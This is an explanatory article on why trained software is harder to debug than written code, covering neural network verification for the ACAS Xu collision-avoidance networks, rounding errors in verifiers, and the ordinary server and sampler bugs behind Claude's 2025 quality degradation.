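# Bugs in trained software: why learned systems are harder to reason about and to repair

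## What a bug is when software is written and when it is trained

A bug is a defect in a computer system that makes it do something its makers or users did not want. For most of the history of computing, people wrote a computer's instructions, and a bug was usually a mistake in them. Since the early 2010s, a growing share of software has been trained instead. Engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on those examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are made this way, as are most speech recognition and machine translation systems, and the vision systems of self-driving cars. These systems also go wrong, and people call the failures bugs, but much of what programmers know about repairing bugs depends on having instructions to read.

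Software engineers distinguish a *fault*, a defect that can make a system behave wrongly, from a *failure*, an occasion on which the system does the wrong thing. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody supplies the input that triggers it. A *residual fault* is one still present after testing and repair, whether known or unknown. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, instead use "failure" for a defect found in operation and "fault" for one found during development. Failures are easier to count than faults. Users see failures, as Cobb and Mills (1990) point out in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, whereas a count of faults is a count of the places that programmers changed in response to failures.

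Whether something is a failure depends on a *specification*, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check behaviour against. Stephen Wolfram observes in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) that a program measured against itself has no bugs, since it always does what it does. Bugs appear when someone compares the program with a separate, usually simpler description.

Checking also requires a *test oracle*, which is the rule, reference answer or human judge that decides whether an output is right. Arithmetic can serve as the oracle for a calculator, but judging a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel depends on somebody's opinion. A poor oracle hides failures. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a long record of operation without failure is evidence of reliability only if the oracle was perfect.

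### Repairing a written program

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns "true" for every year that divides by four. The specification is the Gregorian calendar, in which a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. A user reports that a pension schedule contains the date 29 February 2100. A programmer reproduces the failure by running `is_leap(2100)`, traces the wrong date back to the second line, and changes it:

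```python
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The programmer then adds a test, `assert not is_leap(2100)`, which runs before every later release and fails if the old behaviour comes back. A colleague can read the new line and work out that it is right for all years, including those nobody tested. The original line gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so most users would never have encountered the fault.

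### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its *weights*. Engineers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, and training sets their values. The weights start at random values, and the training code then repeats a short cycle. It runs the network on an example and measures the error between the output and the answer paired with that example. The average error over the training examples is the *loss*. The code then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the example is a stretch of text and the answer is the word that comes next. After a very large number of repetitions, the loss stops falling much, and the engineers freeze the weights.

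A spam filter with four weights is small enough to follow by hand. It checks whether a message contains the word "free", whether it contains a link, and whether the sender is in the user's address book, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose training has produced this formula, where the constant counts as the fourth weight:

score = 2 × free + 2 × link − 0.5 × known sender − 3

A score above zero means spam. A stranger's message with "free" and a link scores 1 and correctly goes to the spam folder. A friend's message that asks "are you free on Saturday?" and links to a restaurant scores 0.5, so it goes there too, even though it isn't spam.

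The error lies in the combination of the four numbers rather than in any single one. Lowering any one of them by a little more than 0.5 would let the friend's message through. The −0.5 for known senders would have worked if the weights for "free" and "link" had been 1.7.

Suppose the engineers add the friend's message to the examples, labeled "not spam", and run one training step. Under the usual loss for such a filter, a score of 0.5 means a 62 percent probability of spam. The correct probability is zero, so a full-size step lowers all four weights by 0.62. The friend's message now scores about −2 and arrives, but the stranger's spam drops from 1 to about −0.9 and arrives too. This is a *regression*, something that worked before an update and fails after it.

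Training for more steps with the stranger's message among the examples would soon make a filter this small handle both cases correctly. Someone looking at the four weights might also argue that the one for known senders is the natural one to lower. Neither fix is easy to apply to a large network. Most of its weights act on the outputs of other weights, nobody has named them, and each was shaped by a huge number of examples, so the network has no counterpart to the second line of `is_leap`.

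### Where a fault can sit

The friend's message could also be misfiled even if the weights are fine. The code that looks up senders might treat capital and small letters as different and so fail to match the friend's address to the address book. This is an ordinary bug in the code around the model. An engineer can find the line and change it, and retraining the filter would be a waste of time.

The training data may instead be at fault. The people who labelled the messages may have marked invitations as spam, or the collection may have held almost no mail from known senders. In reinforcement learning, a score for each of the model's outputs, the *reward signal*, replaces the reference answer. Training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, so the corresponding fault is a score that favours the wrong outputs. The remedy is to correct the data or the reward and train again.

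A fault can also lie in the learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights compute. Even if the code and every label are correct, the system may fail on an input for which the training examples did not determine the right output. Many functions fit any finite set of examples, and training ends at one of them. The risk is greatest on unusual inputs, where a wrong answer barely changes the average error that training reduces. Engineers can add examples near the failure, train further and test again, but they have no line of code or label to correct. The user sees the same lost message whichever kind of fault caused it, so someone has to identify the fault before choosing a repair.

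Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, named the shift from written to trained software in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. In his terms, Software 1.0 is code that people write line by line. For Software 2.0, people supply a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning a game of Go, and a rough skeleton of a network, and a computer searches for weights that meet the goal. The dataset and the skeleton take the place of source code, and training takes the place of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run. When a network fails in hard or rare cases, engineers debug it by adding more labelled examples of those cases.

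Karpathy was enthusiastic about trained networks partly because they avoid some kinds of bugs. One pass through a typical network takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the input and allocates no extra memory, so infinite loops and memory leaks all but disappear. He also conceded that engineers would often have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't, and that networks can fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from their data.

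The comparison between training and compiling is weakest when it comes to tracing faults to their source. Programmers can find faults using a table, produced by the compiler, that links each machine instruction to a line of source code, but ordinary training produces no such table linking weights to training examples.

### Five beliefs about bugs

Boyd Kane, writing in October 2025 about the large language models of that year, argued that the public has learnt sensible lessons from ordinary software and misapplies them to AI. He listed five beliefs that are broadly true of the former and false of the latter:

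1. Faults come from mistakes in the code.
2. Careful reading of the code will find them.
3. A bug, once fixed, stays fixed.
4. The same input gives the same output.
5. Given a specification, developers can build software that meets it.

Kane traces nearly all bad behaviour in language models to their training data, which nobody has read in full. FineWeb, a popular dataset of web text, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of many documents rather than from one, so developers rarely try to trace it and instead retrain on more or better data. Kane's claim is probably too sweeping for a finished product, which also contains a good deal of ordinary code that can fail.

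On repair, he argues that retraining may remove a behaviour from every prompt the developers tried but leave it in place for one they did not. This differs from `is_leap`, where a reader can check the new line for all years. But working programmers may doubt that fixes to written software last. Edward Adams traced the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products, and in most cases, according to Cobb and Mills, an attempt to fix an earlier failure had introduced the cause. Kane claims only that the *same* bug does not return, and he assumes that somebody wrote a test for it.

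In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) give the traditional view that software that fails under certain conditions will always fail under those conditions. Kane exempts programs that run in parallel or across several machines from his generalisation about ordinary software. He allows that a language model would in principle repeat itself if it received exactly the same text. In practice, companies add some randomness to the choice of words, and a missing question mark can change the answer. Sensitivity to small changes is not new. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that digital systems in general respond discontinuously to their inputs, and that their failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

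The deepest difference seems to be in the specifications. Kane says developers can train a model to meet narrow, testable aims such as writing English, but cannot guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime. They also don't know beforehand everything it will be able to do; users have discovered abilities months after release. The rule for leap years existed before the code and covers every input. Nobody has written such rules for most of what a chatbot should do, so developers use examples and human judgements instead. Even where engineers can state a precise requirement, it is hard to prove that a network meets it.

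### Surprises in written programs

Ordinary software can also be opaque. Wolfram looked for bugs in Turing machines, minimal models of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and a small table of rules determines what it writes and where it goes next. He put a number *n* on the tape in binary, ran a machine and read the result. One machine with three internal states returns *n* + 1 for every input from 0 to 6, but it returns 9 for 7 and is wrong for every other number whose binary form ends in 111. Of roughly 4 billion machines with four states, more than 9 million compute *n* + 1 correctly. Another is right for every input up to 62 but returns 72 for 63, so a tester who stopped at 50 would miss the bug.

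Wolfram's explanation is that many programs, including very short ones, are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they do with an input is to run them. His claim about how common such programs are is his own thesis, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can determine what every program will do with every input. He also gives proofs by induction that some of the simplest machines return *n* + 1 for every *n*, so irreducibility does not rule out certainty in particular cases.

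Wolfram found these machines by going through the possible rule tables and picking out those whose outputs matched adding one. Nobody wrote them for that purpose. Choosing a program because it gives the right answers on the inputs tried is closer to training than to programming, so the machine that works until 63 is a good small example of a learned fault. It is correct on a long run of examples and wrong on the next one, yet no entry in its table is a programmer's mistake.

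For software that people did write, Adams's study of IBM products, published in 1984, is the classic evidence. It drew on faults that customers reported from 1975 through 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. Adams estimated how long a user would run the software, on average, before meeting each one. Cobb and Mills give the figures, averaged over the nine products:

| Average use before the failure occurs (years) | Share of fixes (%) | Share of the failures a typical user meets (%) |
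|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

More than 60 percent of the fixes dealt with faults that caused under 3 percent of the trouble, while 1.4 percent of the fixes dealt with more than half of it. The share in the rarest class varied little between products, from 31.2 to 34.3 percent. Later accounts disagree about what this share measures. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as a share of faults and Ladkin as a share of customer reports, while Cobb and Mills label the figures as failures and then treat them as fixes. IBM could see such rare faults only because it had many customers. A failure that one user would meet every 5,000 years occurs about once a year across 5,000 installations.

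A fix costs money to prepare, distribute and install, and can introduce a new design error. Most of the benefit comes from removing a few troublesome faults early. Adams therefore judged that once code had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical user would do better to install a fix only after encountering a problem than to install every fix in advance. Users who did this would choose to leave many known faults in place on their machines.

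The same distribution affects testing. Programmers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

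Cobb and Mills thought the profession had accepted bugs too easily. They cite the 63,000 lines of software in an IBM typewriter, which had millions of users over more than six years and no reported failure. They were, however, promoting the methods used to develop it. According to Ladkin, good practice in 2004 meant less than one defect per thousand delivered lines. Engineers have no comparable figure for a trained network, because nobody has settled what would count as one defect in its weights.

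## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as a network

Engineers rarely have a complete list of right answers to check a trained system against, but they do for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a large table, and researchers then trained small neural networks to imitate the table. In 2017 a group at Stanford University used those networks to show that a computer can sometimes prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in a region, much as a reader can check the repaired `is_leap` for every year.

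### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn necessary), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

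The designers computed a score for every advisory in each of millions of situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing some entries where neighbouring scores were similar left 120 million situations with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the older equipment required a version under about 120 megabytes. Decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes-or-no questions, gave different advice from the table in more than 6 percent of situations at sizes up to 100 megabytes, while a neural network took up only 2.4 megabytes.

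Training with the usual squared-error loss made the scores accurate on average, but the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. When the table called for a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues then raised the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. They attributed this to the network smoothing over the jumps between table entries. A single network took longer to run than a table lookup, so engineers divided the work among 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

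A program can check every possible lookup in the table by going through all the entries, because each lookup rounds an encounter to the nearest entry. A network also accepts the values between those entries, and its advice may change anywhere between two tested points. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that such tests cannot prove a continuous network free of faulty behaviour.

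### How Reluplex proves a property

Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, five outputs and 300 units in between, arranged in six layers. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is *active* when its sum is positive and *inactive* when it is negative.

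If every unit's state is fixed as active or inactive, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its outputs are linear functions of its inputs. Linear programming, a long-established method, can then determine whether any input satisfies a given list of linear inequalities. But the states depend on the input, and each unit has two possible states, so *n* units give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

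Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, proves a property by looking for a counterexample. It takes the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the desired property, and searches for an input that satisfies all of them. If none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits.

A network with two units is small enough to do by hand. Let y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), and suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Two units give four cases:

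| relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | Where this happens | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x |
| active | active | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| inactive | active | nowhere, since x cannot be both below 0 and above 1 | – |

The output is 0 on the first piece, rises from 0 to 1 on the second and stays at 1 on the third, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

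A proof by contradiction reaches the same result without going through the cases. Suppose y is greater than 1. Since relu(x − 1) is never negative, relu(x) must be greater than 1, so x is greater than 1. Both units are then active and y equals 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Reluplex avoids most splits by similar reasoning. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that starts with values that violate some of the constraints and corrects those values step by step. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for the input. It splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting that unit five times. It also narrows the range of each variable, as the argument above did for x. A unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about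 a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. When two ranges contradict each other, the solver abandons the case and can sometimes undo several earlier splits at once.

Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method, including Reluplex, is fast on every instance. Reluplex was still a large practical improvement. The researchers tested five existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The best solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

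### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues then listed ten properties they expected the ACAS Xu networks to have. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one. The times below are totals over the networks tested and exclude runs that timed out.

| | Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
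| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
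| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

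The answers took a total of about ten days of computing. Computing time also depends heavily on the size of the region the property covers. In a separate test on one encounter, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 would not change the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

When checking property 8, the solver found a real fault, an encounter in which the network's advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Anyone could easily reproduce the failure by running the network on that encounter. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network, but a proof applies only to the weights it was made for. After retraining, engineers would have to repeat the proofs for that network and check that the counterexample was gone.

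The 35 counterexamples to property 2 did not lead to a repair. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so an aircraft that has just been told to turn may be told to turn again even when the intruder is far away. On reflection, Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable, so the mistake was in the property they had written.

### Checking the table itself

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) returned to the table and compressed it. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. The diagrams are small because large areas of the ACAS Xu table give the same advice. Five of them, one for each previous advisory, take about 12 megabytes in total and reproduce the advice of every table entry exactly. But they leave out the scores, which ACAS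 Xu needs when it has to deal with several intruders at once.

A computer can check a property on these diagrams without approximation. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed in at least two of the five tables. These failures give only limited support to Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that some properties proved for the networks are false for the tables that the networks imitate. Properties 5 and 7 failed only in tables for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not included in those properties. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so nobody can check them there in their original form. The tables satisfied the other six properties, including property 8, which suggests that the network's violation of property 8 came from training and not from the tables.

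Boniol and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask whether the table or a written property should count as the specification if the two disagree. If the table is the test oracle, every departure from it is an error. By that standard the early networks do badly. Five of them agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of cases where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent where it called for a turn. The figures for turns are well below the 90 to 94 percent that Julian and colleagues reported for their own network, perhaps in part because the two groups used different versions of the table. But in the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the network outperformed the table, so some of its departures may have been improvements.

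Even proofs of all ten properties would not have shown that the network matches the table, because the properties cover only selected regions of the input space. A network can satisfy all ten and still give different advice from the table in a large share of the situations that require a turn. One remedy is a "safety net", which keeps part of the original table and uses it wherever the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 65 megabytes for each of the five tables, compared with half a megabyte for the networks alone.

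### When rounding breaks a proof

The proof that relu(x) − relu(x − 1) never exceeds 1 is correct for real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The widely used 32-bit format cannot represent the odd whole numbers just above 16,777,216. If x is 16,777,218, the computer rounds x − 1 to 16,777,216 and returns 2 instead of 1.

ACAS Xu has no inputs that large, but small rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation and affect both the network and the program that verifies it. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*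 (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that later users sometimes got wrong results.

Jia and Rinard deliberately produced such errors. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a verifier called MIPVerify to prove that slight changes to a given image could not alter the network's answer. They darkened the image until the proof only just succeeded, found the altered version that came closest to changing the answer, and tried tiny random variations of it. They repeated this for 64 images with each of five ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the answer even though the verifier had ruled this out. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

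The darkened images were artificial, chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found similar violations around unaltered test images. Someone still has to search for these violations, so they matter most when an attacker can choose the inputs. They matter less for an aircraft meeting ordinary traffic, although the guarantee is still not quite a proof.

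A verifier can allow for rounding error by proving slightly more than necessary, but Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed margin is safe for every network. It can also round all its bounds conservatively, but it then has to account for exactly how the deployed network does its arithmetic, and a new chip or a faster algorithm can invalidate the result. Restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to coarse steps can eliminate the rounding error, but it requires training a different network.

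Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest in which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. One entrant, Agate, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in its code. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple test for a claim that no counterexample exists. If that claim is false, the error may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

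Rounding makes even checking a counterexample more complicated. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026, they required the input to meet the conditions exactly and ran every network on a fixed version of the software. They concede that borderline results can still depend on details of the calculation.

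### How large a network can be

Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). An ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 weights, is now one of the contest's smaller problems. The largest is VGGNet16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights, from a 2022 set of test problems. The tools attempt networks of these sizes, but a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it. A network's inclusion in the contest therefore does not mean that anyone has proved all its properties.

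The properties to be verified for the largest networks are also narrow. For VGGNet16, each property covers small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify than other networks of similar size. One set of problems uses image transformers cut down to two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. Its properties cover changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value.

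By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). That is nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to prove. A few inequalities define the encounters that Property 3 covers, in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with limits on its heading and on both aircraft's speeds. Nobody has a comparable definition of the conversations in which a chatbot should refuse to help, so developers of language models test samples of behaviour and estimate how often failures occur.

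## Ordinary bugs hidden by a language model: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A language model reaches its users through a large amount of ordinary code, which sends each request to a suitable server, picks words using the model's output, and keeps track of the conversation. A bug in that code can make the answers worse even though the model's weights stay the same. This happened twice to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In August 2025, three bugs overlapped on its servers. In March and April 2026, three unrelated changes lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Both times, users noticed first, and Anthropic took weeks to find all the causes. It then published a postmortem each time, an engineer's account of what went wrong.

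### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate code, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today is", a model might give "sunny" a probability of 0.50, "cold" 0.30 and "mild" 0.15, and divide the remaining 0.05 among tens of thousands of other tokens. Each of these is very unlikely, but together they would come up once in every 20 draws on average, and a long answer takes hundreds of draws.

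Samplers therefore discard the unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable ones. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token.

The sampler has to find the highest probabilities for every token, and an exact search can be slow. A faster method, approximate top-k, divides the list into buckets, keeps only the largest number in each bucket and sorts those. If "sunny" and "cold" land in the same bucket, "cold" is lost. More buckets make such losses rarer, and *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes a formula for choosing how many to use. The version in JAX, a programming library for numerical work, has a default target of finding 95 percent of the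 true top *k*. But the method should never lose the most probable token, because it is always the largest in its bucket.

### Three faults on the servers

The earliest bug described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of its Claude Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic across machines, the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

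A conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent. Engineers corrected the routing rules on 4 September, and the fix had reached all three services by 18 September.

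A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally caused a high probability to be assigned to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Some people who asked a question in English may have found a Thai greeting in the reply, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change. The postmortem does not include the share of requests affected. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

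*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes an earlier public notice that probably described the same fault, since the models and dates match. According to the notice, the problem affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and came from a new version of the software that runs the model.

The third fault was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. New sampling code triggered it on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code for that model too as a precaution.

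### The workaround that hid the compiler fault

The compiler fault was older than the new sampling code, but an earlier repair had hidden it. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU sampler occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when it should always choose that token. Engineers added code to work around the problem.

They later traced this failure to rounding. Claude's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor works in 32 bits, and by default the compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could therefore give different results for which token was the most probable. In a simplified case, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation sets the cutoff at the precise figure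 and another compares the rounded figure with that cutoff, the token falls below it and is discarded.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampler that fixed the rounding problem. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k. Without it, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, which it should always keep. This happened only with certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a server processes together).

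The engineers reasoned soundly from what they knew. They had found and repaired the cause of one failure, but no test had shown them that the workaround was also preventing another.

The fault was hard to diagnose because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU, and shared it with the compiler's engineers. Anthropic also found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximate version, and switched to it, which avoided the compiler fault. Engineers at the two companies were still working on a fix for the compiler when Anthropic published the postmortem on 17 September.

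### Why identical prompts get different answers

While the compiler fault was active, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. That inconsistency would be a useful clue in most written programs, but it is normal in a language model. The sampler usually chooses at random, and answers can differ even at temperature 0, when it does not.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, explains why. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He points out that a graphics chip (GPU) can multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. This counts against the common explanation that results vary because the chip's many cores finish, and so add numbers, in an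 unpredictable order.

According to He, the main cause is the batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the software divides long sums among the cores differently depending on how many requests are in the group. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The server would give the same answers to exactly the same group of requests, but a user can't control what other people send.

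To measure the effect, the lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, where the birthplace began, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each later token depends on the text before it, so a small difference can lead to a quite different answer.

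The lab then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

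*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations hardly affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantially affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has several plausible ways to continue. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or type of GPUs also changes the output, and that 32-bit arithmetic removes most of the variation. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts a random number generator, makes the sampler's random draws repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't make the arithmetic repeatable.

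Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, so the variation isn't a failure, but it makes failures harder to investigate. Kane assumed that the same text would be enough to repeat an answer, but on a shared server the batch size must also be the same. An engineer who has only the user's prompt doesn't know the batch size.

### Why detection took weeks

Engineers notice quickly when a service returns error messages instead of answers. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) first publicly reported such errors at 10:34 UTC and announced a fix at 10:40. But the faults of August 2025 mostly produced plausible, lower-quality answers, and the routing fault lasted 30 days before engineers deployed a fix.

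Users began to complain in early August, but such complaints are common and often mistaken. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, many people accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied changing it significantly. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent.

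Its evaluations did not show the decline. If each task takes one request, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests can lower the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if it turns every affected answer from right to wrong. The real effect was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming assistant that makes a syntax error can run the code, read the error message and correct the line, so the task still counts as a success.

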